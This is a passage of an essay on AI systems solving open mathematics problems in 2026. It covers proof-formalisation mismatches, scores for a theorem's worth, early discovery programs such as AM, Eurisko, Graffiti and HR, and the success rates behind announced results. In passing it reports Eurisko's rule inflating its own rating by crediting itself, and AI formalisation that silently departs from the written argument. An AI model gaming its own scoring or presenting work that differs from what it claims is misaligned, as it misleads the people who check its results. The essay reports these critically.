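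The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules for the prize require a qualifying publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. The hypothesis could still turn out to be unproved if every checker had the same flaw or if experts had misread Mathlib's statement for more than a year, but both seem very unlikely.

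### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

Another of the Clay Institute's prize problems is whether a smooth three-dimensional fluid flow governed by the Navier–Stokes equations always stays smooth. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced on 8 September that an internal system had proved that such a flow can break down. The company released a written proof and a Lean version. According to the description of the code, OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, one formal theorem is that for every positive viscosity, there are a smooth starting flow and a smooth outside force for which no smooth solution with bounded energy lasts forever. A second theorem is similar but covers flows that repeat in space. The prize problem lists both as possible answers.

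A month later, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, showed that the Lean code and the paper do not contain the same proof. They begin with a small example of how this can happen. The polynomial

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x ≥ −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra an incorrect proof that factors it as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 this gives −1, but p(0) is 1. Asked to write the argument in Lean, the model returned a valid proof with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Anyone who saw only that the Lean code compiled might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

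One of the mismatches in OpenAI's proof concerns a lemma that takes a periodic function F of two variables and finds a function whose derivative in a fixed direction is F. The paper claims that bounds on the derivatives of F up to order m + 4 are enough to control the solution's derivatives up to order m. The closest Lean theorem requires bounds up to order m + 5. Both arguments break F into waves and have to show that an infinite sum is finite. In the paper, the terms shrink like the inverse cube of the frequency, which is fast enough in two dimensions. The Lean proof uses terms that shrink like the inverse fourth power, which requires one more derivative.

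The other, larger mismatch is in a bound on a quantity involving pressure, which the paper uses to show that two solutions are the same. The paper's bound depends only on the size of the difference between their velocities, while the Lean version also depends on how sharply that difference varies in space. The paper's proof relies on a cited theorem about a certain operator, but the Lean proof needs only an easier case of that theorem.

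Bastounis and colleagues trace such differences to the way AI systems formalise proofs. The system starts with a correct formal statement and a written argument, and revises its Lean code until it compiles. Nothing in this loop tests whether the code follows the written argument. If that argument is wrong, the system can succeed only by departing from it. Translating the finished code back into prose doesn't solve the problem, because someone would then have to check the translation.

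They also prove that faithful translation is, in general, harder than the halting problem, partly because the meaning of a sentence can depend on an unsolved question. For instance, "the smallest even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes" names a number only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. Like the worst-case results on SAT, this theorem gives little indication of how often translation fails in ordinary papers, where experts agree about what nearly every sentence means. The examples from OpenAI's code are better evidence that translation fails in practice.

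The study does not claim that OpenAI's paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the Navier–Stokes problem, but by a different argument from the paper's. OpenAI replied that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. This is compatible with the study and concedes its main point, since Lean would then have checked only one of them. A mathematician who wants to use the m + 4 lemma elsewhere still has to check the paper's proof of it by hand. The final theorem does not depend on that check, because the Lean proof never uses this stronger lemma.

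In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians said they believed the 166-page paper was technically correct but that they had learned very little from it. James Maynard of Oxford said that extracting any human understanding from the paper had been very difficult.

### Proof length divided by statement length

By late 2026, AI systems could formalise whole fields quickly. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* (2026) reports that Meta's attempt to formalise 26 textbooks, published in May, was full of errors. In September, Anthropic's agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, in about 13 million lines, to the satisfaction of experts, and by November the company could do it in 30 hours. The start-up Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a proof of tens of thousands of pages, and reported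 finding 96 minor errors in 47 published papers along the way. As checking gets faster, choosing what to prove and what to read becomes a larger part of the work, and a proof checker doesn't help with those choices. Lean's public leaderboard for AI formalisation, for example, accepts any correct proof of a listed problem, however unreadable.

Barkeshli and colleagues look for a measure of worth that a computer could apply without knowing what people care about. Let l(P) be the length of the shortest way to write a statement P, and let m(P) be the complexity of its simplest proof, which one can take as the number of steps. Their efficiency measure is the ratio

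E(P) = m(P) / l(P)

A theorem scores highly if it is short to state but takes a lot of work to prove.

The theorem "1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4" has 11 symbols if "and" counts as one. The usual rules for addition prove the first half in two steps and the second in three, and joining them takes one more. The ratio of steps to symbols is therefore 6/11, or about 0.55. A theorem with 30 symbols whose shortest proof has 60,000 steps would have a ratio of 2,000.

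Joining theorems with "and" doesn't raise the score. If A and B have the ratios m(A)/l(A) and m(B)/l(B), the simplest proof of "A and B" needs at most m(A) + m(B) + 1 steps, and the statement as written has l(A) + l(B) + 1 symbols. Its ratio therefore cannot exceed the largest of A's ratio, B's ratio and 1. The endless conjunctions in an exhaustive list of theorems stay near the bottom of the ranking.

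The measure can overrate corollaries. The special case of Fermat's Last Theorem for one large exponent is nearly as short as the full theorem and may be nearly as hard to prove from scratch, but it adds very little once the full theorem is available. Barkeshli and colleagues therefore count a theorem as new only if it is hard to prove *from what the agent already has in memory*. If that includes Fermat's Last Theorem, the special case takes one step to prove and its ratio drops sharply.

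m(P) is hard to calculate for a real theorem. Any known proof gives only an upper limit, and Alpöge expects that his proof could be shortened a lot. Finding the true minimum may require searching through all the shorter candidates. m(P) also depends on the axioms. G, the sentence that states it has no short proof, has an astronomical ratio in Peano arithmetic but a far smaller one when the consistency axiom is added.

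The ratio filters out trivial statements, but it also has a deeper weakness, which is that it gives high scores to hard facts that have little further use. Hardly anyone needs G for anything, but no theorem of ordinary mathematics could match its score. The Pythagorean triples result, with its enormous proof, would outrank most of number theory. Anyone can easily produce more statements like these by taking a long computation and stating its result.

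### Value as compression

Another way to measure a theorem's worth is by how much it shortens other proofs. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that an agent could rank its theorems by how much each one compresses the whole network of proofs.

A simple version is easy to calculate. Suppose that u other proofs need a theorem whose own proof takes m steps, and that citing it takes one step. Without the theorem, those proofs repeat its argument u times, at a cost of um steps. With it, they cost m steps once and then one step per citation. The saving is

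um − m − u

The table applies both measures to four statements. All the figures are invented except the length and proof of the conjunction and the length of the law.

| Statement | Length | Shortest proof | Efficiency | Other proofs that use it | Steps saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4 | 11 | 6 | 0.55 | 1 | −1 |
| x + y = y + x | 7 | 20 | 2.9 | 10,000 | 189,980 |
| A deep theorem | 30 | 60,000 | 2,000 | 10 | 539,990 |
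| The result of a long computation | 40 | 10^9 | 25 million | 0 | −10^9 |

Ranking by efficiency puts the computation first and gives almost no weight to the law that addition works in either order, whereas ranking by compression counts the law's 10,000 uses and puts the computation last. The compression ranking is closer to how mathematicians talk about their subject, since they value many easily proved lemmas for being useful everywhere.

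Compression is hard to measure in advance, though, because the proofs that will use a theorem may not exist yet. A program can count past uses but has to guess future ones. Every stored theorem also gives a search more options at each step, which the formula leaves out. (Whether stored theorems make a prover stronger in practice is a question for a later section.)

Compression may also explain why human mathematics is such a small part of what follows from the axioms. Michael Freedman, one of the three, and other colleagues have argued that the number of valid deductions grows exponentially with their length, while the number that people value grows only polynomially, because people choose mathematics that definitions and lemmas can compress. If, for example, there were 10ⁿ theorems of length n and n³ of them were worth having, that would be one in ten million at length 10 and a million out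 of 10¹⁰⁰ at length 100.

If the claim is right, almost all the effort in exhaustive deduction goes into theorems that aren't worthwhile, and the wasted share grows as statements get longer. The claim is hard to test because people have written only a finite amount of mathematics, and their time limits how fast they can add to it. Slow growth in that record could come from the shortage of mathematicians as easily as from the nature of good mathematics. Even if the worthwhile theorems form a thin set, they are hard to find without a way to recognise them.

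### Programs that generated their own theorems

People have been building programs to recognise interesting mathematics since the 1970s. The first famous one was AM, which Douglas Lenat described in his 1976 thesis at Stanford. AM started with about 115 simple concepts, such as sets and lists, and roughly 250 rules of thumb for making new concepts and noticing patterns in examples. One rule was to look at extreme cases. After AM had defined divisors, it looked at numbers with very few of them and arrived at the primes. It also conjectured that every number has a unique prime factorisation and came up with Goldbach's conjecture, but it didn't prove anything.

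AM kept a list of possible tasks and rated each by the reasons in its favour, such as an unexpected link between two concepts. This worked well near the starting concepts. As AM moved further away, its rules suited the new concepts less and less, and it spent its time on dull ones. In 1984 Lenat and John Seely Brown attributed part of the early success to the programming language, Lisp. AM wrote its concepts as short Lisp programs, and small changes to such programs often happen to give meaningful mathematics. So AM's good candidates may have come more from its use of Lisp than from the way it rated tasks.

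Lenat's next program, Eurisko, could also change its own rules, and it rated each rule by the discoveries the rule had helped to make. One new rule soon reached nearly the highest rating. Lenat found that the rule looked for valuable discoveries and added its own name to the list of contributors.

Siemion Fajtlowicz developed the program Graffiti at the University of Houston from the mid-1980s. It generated inequalities between numerical properties of a graph (a network of points and links) and kept those that held for every graph in its database. One was that the average distance between points in a connected graph is at most the size of the largest set of points with no links between them. Fan Chung proved it in 1988.

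True inequalities are easy to produce, so Fajtlowicz gave Graffiti a stricter test. The program kept a new inequality only if it gave a tighter limit than all the existing ones for at least one stored graph. If a quantity is 3 for some graph and the best existing upper limit is 5, a new inequality passes if it lowers the limit to 4. This removed much of the repetition, but the test depended on which graphs were in the database. A false conjecture survived until somebody supplied a counterexample, and an inequality could pass by being slightly tighter on one unusual graph while revealing little about graphs in general. Mathematicians chose which of the surviving conjectures to work on.

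Simon Colton's HR, a program from the late 1990s named after Hardy and Ramanujan, built new concepts from old ones with a small set of general rules. When two concepts had the same examples, it made a conjecture and sent it to a theorem prover and a program that looks for counterexamples. One concept it invented was numbers whose count of divisors is itself a divisor, such as 9, which has three divisors. HR conjectured that the odd ones are all squares. This is true because every divisor of an odd number is odd, so the count of divisors must be odd, and only squares have an odd number of divisors.

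HR ranked its concepts by a weighted sum of scores for qualities such as novelty and simplicity. The user set the weights, so the ranking partly reflected the user's taste. The novelty score compared each concept only with HR's other concepts, so it could not show whether a concept had already been published. In 1990, for example, two mathematicians had published one of HR's classes of numbers under another name.

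Minimo, which Gabriel Poesia and colleagues presented in 2024, replaced hand-written rules for judging which conjectures are interesting with training. It starts with only axioms, such as those of arithmetic. A single language model proposes conjectures, guides the search for their proofs, and trains on the results. Minimo favors conjectures that it can prove only with difficulty, which it measures by how low a probability the current model gave the successful proof. As the model improves, earlier conjectures become easy and it has to look for harder ones.

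This gives Minimo a steady supply of exercises at the right level, but how hard a statement is for a particular prover is weak evidence of its worth. A statement can be hard because it is convoluted, or because the model is bad at one kind of step. Minimo's ranking shares the main weakness of the efficiency measure, and its standard of difficulty changes whenever the model does.

### Whether worth depends on people

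These failures suggest an objection to ranking theorems by formula at all. People value a theorem because it answers a question they care about, helps them build something or makes a subject clearer, and a network of formal proofs shows none of those reasons. Even a score based on compression needs a list of proofs to compress. If the list covers every provable statement, nearly all of the proofs are useless, and a lemma could score well just by shortening those. If the list covers only human mathematics, people's purposes already determine most of the ranking.

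Barkeshli and colleagues accept part of this. They compare mathematics with the history of life, in which natural selection constrains what can evolve but many features depend on chance. Their criteria for a machine that discovers mathematics include a reason for each choice, which may be a formal score, and independent tests of those choices, including human evaluation.

A better reply is that people need to supply only the goals. Once someone has said which problems matter, it is a factual question which lemmas shorten their solutions, so a computer can look for those lemmas without sharing anyone's taste. People with different goals would get different rankings from the same collection of theorems.

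The Riemann Hypothesis shows how a theorem can be useful for such goals before anybody understands its proof. Mathematicians have spent decades proving results of the form "if the hypothesis is true, then X", so a proof of the hypothesis would immediately give them every X. In 1997, four mathematicians showed that the generalised hypothesis implies that every odd number above 5 is a sum of three primes. Harald Helfgott's later proof doesn't need the hypothesis but runs to more than 500 pages. For that theorem alone, 17 million lines of Lean would be far too many, so their value comes from all the other results that need the same hypothesis.

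Fewer results depend on the Navier–Stokes theorem. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University told NPR that deeper insight into the equations would probably give researchers a new toolkit for complicated flows, which could lead to better models of turbulence. To get that toolkit, people would first have to understand the ideas in the proof.

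## How many open problems were within reach of known mathematics

A proof of an open problem shows that the axioms had settled the question all along, but not how hard the proof was to find. Between October 2025 and October 2026, AI companies announced solutions to several hundred open problems. A solved problem is good evidence of an overhang in known mathematics if it meets three requirements:

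- *The ingredients were available.* Mathematicians had already published the definitions and techniques that the proof combines.
- *The model derived the answer.* It did not find the answer in a paper or remember it from training.
- *More computation was enough.* The same model, without retraining, could reach the proof by working for longer or making more attempts.

Overhang, defined as (R ∩ W) − D, can include theorems whose proofs need new concepts, because a model that invents a concept during a long run has still reasoned from what it held. People often make the stronger claim that the literature already contained every idea a proof needed and somebody only had to combine them. It is difficult to judge whether the ideas were already there, because almost any proof looks like a combination of known steps once someone has read it.

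### Answers that were already in print

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to 10 unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on 11 more. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that GPT-5 had found the answers in published papers. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the online catalogue of Erdős problems, called the announcement "a dramatic misinterpretation". On his site, "open" meant only that he did not know of a solution.

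The ten problems are not evidence of overhang, because GPT-5 derived none of the solutions. The search was still useful, and the mathematician Terence Tao thought literature searches were the most immediate use of AI in mathematics. The episode also shows that an "open" label in a catalogue is weak evidence that a problem is unsolved.

Models can also draw on the literature without copying a whole answer. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom describe a spectrum from reproducing a published solution to recombining known results in ways that amount to real research. They add that it can be hard to place a given solution on this spectrum.

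### The unit-distance problem

In 1946 Erdős studied how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine points in a row with unit spacing give eight pairs, and a three-by-three grid with the same spacing gives 12. Erdős showed that a finer grid does better if its spacing is well chosen. With a spacing of 1/5, each point well inside the grid has 12 others at distance 1, because 25 = 0² + 5² = 3² + 4² and the order and signs can vary. With a spacing of 1/√325 it has 24, because 325 = 1² + 18² = 6² + 17² = 10² + 15². Such grids give about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs for some constant C, which grows only slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better.

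OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. The proof shows that for infinitely many n, some arrangement has at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that δ can be 0.014. This exponent is so small that n has to grow by a factor of about 3 × 10^21 before n^0.014 doubles, but any fixed exponent above zero eventually gives more pairs than Erdős's grids.

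Erdős's construction relies on the Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi where a and b are integers. The new proof replaces them with larger number systems that contain many more differences of length one. It uses infinite class field towers and Golod–Shafarevich theory to show that suitable systems exist. Number theorists knew both well but had not expected them to matter for points in the plane.

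Mathematicians outside OpenAI checked the proof and wrote a companion paper, and several of them thought the ingredients had been available. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* quotes Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, saying the model did not invent anything fundamentally new. Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard thought that if the experts who studied the proof had spent as much time looking for a counterexample, they would have found one. Most people had believed the conjecture and tried to prove it instead. Wood also said the literature contained very similar ideas that the model had not credited.

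Arul Shankar, a number theorist, thought the proof showed that AI models can have original ideas. His view is compatible with Bubeck's, because seeing where an old tool applies can take an original idea. Wood's claim is harder to test, since the experts had already seen the answer. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto said the model had been lucky to hit a case where experts had missed a fairly simple approach, but he guessed that such cases are not rare.

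### A better bound on the zeros of the zeta function

Before the November proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of the zeta function's non-trivial zeros have real part 1/2. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had raised this lower bound to 67.2%.

In 1973 Hugh Montgomery introduced techniques for studying the zeros of the Riemann zeta function that assumed the Riemann hypothesis. Recent papers by Aryan and by Baluyot, Goldston, Suriajaya and Turnage-Butterbaugh made those techniques work without the assumption. Claude combined these papers with one by Bombieri from 2000 and added an inequality that bounds the rank of a quadratic form using two averages. The simplest inequality of this type is that if r non-zero numbers have sum S and their squares have sum Q, then r is at least S²/Q. For example, if the sum is 10 and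 the squares add up to 25, there must be at least four numbers.

This case also gives unusually direct evidence that more computation was enough. An Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician asked Claude to attempt the Riemann Hypothesis itself. Claude tried 650 ideas, and all of them failed. He told it to try again, and about 60 copies worked for a day and a half. His later messages were mostly variants of "keep going". Together, the two sessions used 31 million output tokens, which would cost $775 at an illustrative price of $25 per million. This is only one case, and nobody has reported how often the same model would succeed from a fresh start.

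The copies downloaded 54 papers to check whether anyone had already published the result. Claude and another employee wrote a Lean proof, which passed Comparator, a program that confirms a Lean file proves exactly the intended statement. Two specialists, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, also examined the paper.

### Ten results for about $2,000

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI published ten results by an early version of its Astra model, on problems ranging from sphere packing to group theory. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the tokens needed to find all the solutions would have cost roughly $2,000 at the public prices of GPT-5.6 Sol. People then used the same Astra model to write the manuscripts, and the model wrote a Lean proof of each result. SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that none of the results had been peer-reviewed and that mathematicians still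 had to confirm that the formal statements matched the problems.

One of the ten problems concerns two players who share quantum entanglement but can't communicate. A referee asks each player a question. Suppose they win at most 90% of the time. If the referee plays n rounds at once, their chance of winning all of them may exceed 0.9ⁿ, because they can coordinate their answers across rounds. In 2016 the computer scientist Henry Yuen proved that the chance falls at least as fast as some power of 1/n. OpenAI's model proved that it falls exponentially.

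Yuen (2026) writes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that the new proof starts where his paper stopped and goes further with techniques that specialists in two other fields probably know "in some collective fashion". So the mathematics the proof needed may have been available, though perhaps no single person knew all of it. Yuen had not yet checked the whole proof, and he could not say why anyone would have thought to try this approach. About a month earlier he had given the problem to GPT-5.5, which made little progress.

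### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by another unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that the company had given its agents about 4,000 problems. Most results came from one fixed procedure and took, on average, computation equivalent to about three hours of reasoning by ChatGPT Pro. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* names two exceptions, one about a region where the Riemann zeta function has no zeros.

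The three-hour figure is for the results, and OpenAI has not published the time spent on each problem. If all 4,000 attempts took three hours each, they took 12,000 hours in total, or about 32 hours for each family. Failed attempts may well have taken longer.

Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because a sign error invalidated the argument in one and the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 others. At release, 127 of the solved problems came with formal proofs. By late November, about 42% of the main results had them, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be right or repairable but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones.

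The 127 formal proofs give the firmest lower bound on how many open problems were within reach. Unless many of the formal statements are wrong, one model could solve more than a hundred open problems, typically with a few hours of computation each. The worthwhile ones were part of that model's overhang until OpenAI posed them to it.

It is less clear how many were worthwhile. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own field. He found seven relevant, and only one had a formal proof. Some mathematicians suspected that the model had posed certain questions itself, because they doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of such specialised ones. If so, some of these problems may have been open only because no one had posed them before. Others are clearly famous. The blogger Zvi, in *New Math from OpenAI*, cites a count that the release covered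 90 problems from a list of the 500 most important open ones.

### New instruments and established methods

Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, looked for new ideas in 38 of the 372 families, chosen because their problems were prominent. For each family, an AI system read the manuscript, picked out up to three devices that made the proof work, and compared them with earlier literature. Xie calls these devices "instruments". They include lemmas, constructions and ways of organising a proof. The system then gave them one of four grades:

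- *New*, if it found no precedent for the instrument, even if the parts were classical.
- *New combination*, if the ingredients were established but their combination or use appeared to be new.
- *Incremental*, if the instrument was a variation on an established technique.
- *Unclear*, if the evidence did not support a definite grade.

Xie gives no totals because many families received mixed grades. In a rough count of the published tables, the central instrument is labelled simply as new in 16 families, as a combination in nine and as incremental in one. The other 12 have mixed labels, such as "combination leaning new".

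Several manuscripts apply an established method in a new setting. One concerns a conjecture of Chowla, which roughly states that whether a whole number has an even or odd number of prime factors is unrelated to whether its neighbour has an even or odd number. The argument uses a 2009 theorem by Mark Braverman about which patterns simple logic circuits cannot detect. Both the theorem and the conjecture were public, so the case resembles Swanson's link between fish oil and Raynaud's.

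At least one lemma, from a manuscript about three-layer circuits, has already been useful elsewhere. Xie used it to obtain a lower bound for circuits with every larger fixed number of layers. The proof is to appear in a separate paper.

Xie also found several uncredited precedents. A manuscript about charged particles uses a quantity related to work by Cheverry and Ibrahim. The summary of the model's reasoning cites them six times, but the manuscript never does. Another manuscript solves a problem about operator algebras, but a preprint by Tanaka had proved the same existence theorem and a little more two weeks earlier. That manuscript does acknowledge Tanaka's result.

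These grades are weak evidence of novelty. The system could find a precedent only in the literature it examined, and for some families it relied on retrieved sources and its own memory without a fresh search. Nobody compiled the Lean proofs for the study. Famous problems may also need more new ideas than the other 334 families did. An instrument could be graded "new" even if every part of it was classical, and Xie found no new foundational theory on the scale of motives or perfectoid spaces, two frameworks that reorganised large areas of modern geometry.

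### Successes without failures

The number of solutions a company announces doesn't show its success rate unless the company also reports how many problems it tried. At $200 per attempt, ten announced solutions could come from 20 attempts costing $4,000 or from 1,000 attempts costing $200,000.

Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, noted that OpenAI had not reported how many problems its model had failed to solve. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, OpenAI's Noam Brown acknowledged that the company had tried other major problems without success. The October release does have a total, about 4,000 problems, but OpenAI has not named the ones its model failed on. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* adds that the company published only the results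 it judged significant enough. Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives 9.3%, but this counts families and leaves out any solution OpenAI considered too minor.

The research organisation Epoch AI avoided this problem by fixing the list in advance. From the 652 Erdős problems then open, Bloom chose the 68 conjectures that seemed most interesting and most difficult. A solution to any of them by a person would have deserved a paper in a high-level journal. Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt at each conjecture, with no internet access and a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A model had to prove the conjecture or its negation in Lean.

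| Solver of the 68 conjectures | Solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1, one attempt each at $300 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt at $300 | 2 (3%) |
| GPT-6 Astra, repeated attempts, many with larger budgets | 5 (7%) |
| Anyone, by 29 October 2026 | 17 (25%) |

Astra's 68 attempts had a combined budget of about $20,000, or roughly $10,000 per solution. All the attempts, including the less systematic ones, cost more than $220,000 for five solutions, or about $44,000 each. Astra finished 172 attempts on 56 of the other conjectures and solved none. The last row comes from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which credits many of the later solutions to OpenAI's October release.

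### Why a 3% success rate does not carry over

The 3% figure could easily have been different, even for these 68 conjectures. If they were a random sample from a larger group, two successes would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.4% to 10%. The figure is also sensitive to small changes in the budget. Astra's prices were higher than the researchers had assumed, so its attempts ran past $300. It disproved a third conjecture at a cost of $405, but the researchers did not count that result.

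The 68 conjectures are not a random sample either. Bloom left out most of the easier problems in his catalogue, and seven of his choices concern Sidon sets (sets in which all sums of two members are different), so one insight might settle several of them. Google DeepMind's earlier result of nine problems out of 353 came from a less selective list, and Adamczewski and Bloom count only four of those nine as full Erdős problems that were unambiguously solved.

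The requirement to write a Lean proof lowers the rate by an unknown amount. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the unit-distance proof as an example. It took 18 pages in prose but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because the Lean version had to include a proof of a deep theorem that the prose version could cite. A model with $300 to spend might find such an argument and run out of money before formalising it.

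A list of open problems may also include some that no method can solve. A problem set called *First Proof* avoids this by using questions that mathematicians have already answered with short, unpublished proofs. In its second round, referees passed a solution from at least one of four AI systems for seven of the ten problems. That rate is far above 3%, but these problems came from their authors' recent work, and nobody had spent decades trying to solve them.

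There is also no fixed set of all open problems for which to calculate a success rate, because anyone can make a new open problem by multiplying two large primes and asking for the factors. A success rate is informative only for a list that someone chose for a stated reason.

### Neglected problems

One explanation for the successes is that many of the problems were easy and few people had tried them. Bloom thinks this is true of many of the Erdős problems AI systems have solved. They were obscure until his website popularised them, and their solutions were straightforward changes to well-known techniques. Before FrontierMath Erdős, he estimated that AI had solved only three to five problems as significant as the 68.

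Neglect explains the unit-distance problem less well, because many mathematicians had worked on it. But they had neglected the possibility that the conjecture was false. Mathematicians may have done the same with other conjectures, since Astra disproved two of the five it resolved for Epoch. Several of the October manuscripts also claim counterexamples to famous conjectures, including Hadwiger's conjecture on colouring graphs and two of Kaplansky's conjectures in algebra.

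The Erdős–Sós conjecture is the best evidence that even a well-studied problem can have a short proof in the expected direction. It dates from 1962 and states that every graph with n points and more than (k − 2)n/2 links contains every tree with k points (a tree is a connected graph without loops), provided n is at least k. With ten points, for example, 11 links are enough to guarantee every tree with four points. Mathematicians had proved many special cases. Astra proved the whole conjecture for $363, in one of three attempts, by counting the same thing in two ways:

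1. Take a graph with n points and m links. List the points in any order, then choose a point in the list that is linked to the first one.
2. Each link gives 2(n − 1)! such choices, because either end can come first and the remaining points can come in any order. The total is therefore 2m(n − 1)!.
3. An induction shows that if the graph does not contain a certain tree with k points, the total is at most (k − 2)n!.
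4. Dividing both totals by 2(n − 1)! gives m ≤ (k − 2)n/2. So any graph with more links must contain the tree.

Almost all the difficulty is in finding the induction for step 3. Bloom calls the proof surprisingly short and elegant. It needs no recent theory, so the conjecture was apparently within reach for decades, although none of the people who worked on the conjecture found it.

### Better search or better questions

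Newer models are clearly better at finding such proofs with the same budget. Epoch's results show this if we leave out the two benchmark successes that drew attention to those problems in the first place. In the additional attempts on the same two problems, Astra succeeded eight times out of eight, always for less than $300. The four other models had one attempt each at both problems and failed all eight. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, the chance that Astra would have made exactly the eight successful ones is one in 12,870. (Some of Astra's extra attempts used a different agent set-up, so the comparison is not perfect.)

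Yuen's experience with GPT-5.5 supports the same conclusion, but more weakly, because he describes only an informal try. Nobody has reported how GPT-5.5 performs on his problem when given a thousand attempts.

Sometimes an older model hasn't proved a result only because nobody has asked it to. Zvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes a claim that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable proved the existence of non-sofic groups, one of the ten August results, in ordinary chat sessions. If the claim is true, that result may have been overhang in both models. But these sessions took place after OpenAI's announcement. A user who already knows that a problem has been solved, and which way the answer goes, can choose a better prompt and persist longer. A model with internet access could also have read the published proof.

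The increase from five to 17 solved conjectures in Epoch's set is further evidence of better search. Some of the conjectures that Astra had repeatedly failed to solve were solved within weeks, many of them by a newer model that typically needed only a few hours per result. Astra's failures therefore did not show that the problems were beyond AI.

### New concepts

If a newer model succeeds because it invents a concept that older models could not have found, "better search" leaves out the most important part of the improvement. Sixteen "new" labels in Xie's tables suggest that the October model did invent useful devices. But inventing a suitable lemma is also part of searching for a proof, as the earlier examples of definitions and lemmas showed. Invention is a separate explanation from better search only if older models would fail to invent the device even with far more attempts.

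The evidence for that is thin so far. The people who know the unit-distance and zeta-zeros proofs best say that they combine known tools in unfamiliar ways, and the October manuscripts have had little expert review. Bloom thinks the most difficult of Astra's five Erdős proofs is the one about how many links a graph can have before it must contain a given smaller graph. He expects it will take some time even to work out how this proof relates to earlier research.

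Neglect and better search therefore explain most of the results that mathematicians have checked. Experts who have approached a problem from only one side leave other approaches untried, and a better model is more likely to find a successful one within a limited budget.

### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Researchers could measure neglect by recording how much work people have put into each problem before the models try it. If neglect is the main cause, the success rate should fall steeply as the number of earlier papers rises. OpenAI could do this now with its 4,000 problems. Sutherland has asked the company to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which would let others do the same.

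To find out whether older models had the same overhang, testers should give them 10 or 100 times the original budget on recently solved problems. The models must have no internet access, and their training data must end before anyone published a solution. Epoch's set is suitable because every model Epoch had evaluated by the end of October had a published training cutoff no later than June 2026. If GPT-5.5 eventually proves the conjectures that Astra proved for under $300, they were part of GPT-5.5's overhang too. If its success rate stays at zero whatever the budget, Astra has probably gained an ability that GPT-5.5 lacked.

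Testing whether a proof needed a new concept requires giving an older model a hint. One group of attempts would receive the definition or lemma that Xie labelled as new. Another would receive an equally long hint made only of published lemmas that the proof also uses, and a third would receive no hint. If both hints help about equally, the older model mainly needed a smaller search. If only the new definition or lemma helps, the model was missing that concept.

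## Whether more theorems make an AI more capable

An AI that proves a thousand new theorems has stored a thousand more statements, but it may be no more capable in any other way. One old argument even implies that it has learned nothing. A valid conclusion is true in every situation where its premises are true, so it can't rule out anything the premises hadn't already ruled out.

### The scandal of deduction

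The argument depends on a standard way of measuring information, which D’Agostino and Floridi (2009) explain in *The enduring scandal of deduction*. The less likely a statement was, the more it tells us. A statement P with probability Pr(P) carries

−log₂ Pr(P)

bits. The boiler example has three things to find out: whether the pump has lost power, whether the tank is filling, and whether the boiler will run dry. That makes eight possible situations. If they are equally likely, the three premises together carry 3 bits, because they leave only one of the eight. Adding "the boiler will run dry" leaves the same one, so the conclusion carries no further bits.

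For any theorem, the statement "if the axioms are true, so is the theorem" holds in all possible situations, so its probability is 1 and its information is zero. By this measure, mathematicians learned nothing from the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. In 1973 Jaakko Hintikka called this the "scandal of deduction" and asked what point logic and mathematics would have if deduction gave no information.

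Carl Hempel argued that a theorem is new only in the psychological sense that we hadn't noticed we were already committed to it. Ludwig Wittgenstein thought that in a suitable notation we could see by inspection that a conclusion follows. A truth table is such a notation for statements built from "and", "or" and "not", but a table for n basic statements has 2^n rows. For first-order logic, which adds "for all", no program can decide in every case whether a conclusion follows.

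Hintikka distinguished depth information, which deduction never increases, from surface information, which a program can calculate and which grows when an argument brings in new individuals. But he counted all reasoning that uses only "and", "or" and "not" as uninformative. The 200-terabyte proof about Pythagorean triples is reasoning of this kind, so his account is wrong about one of the clearest cases of informative deduction.

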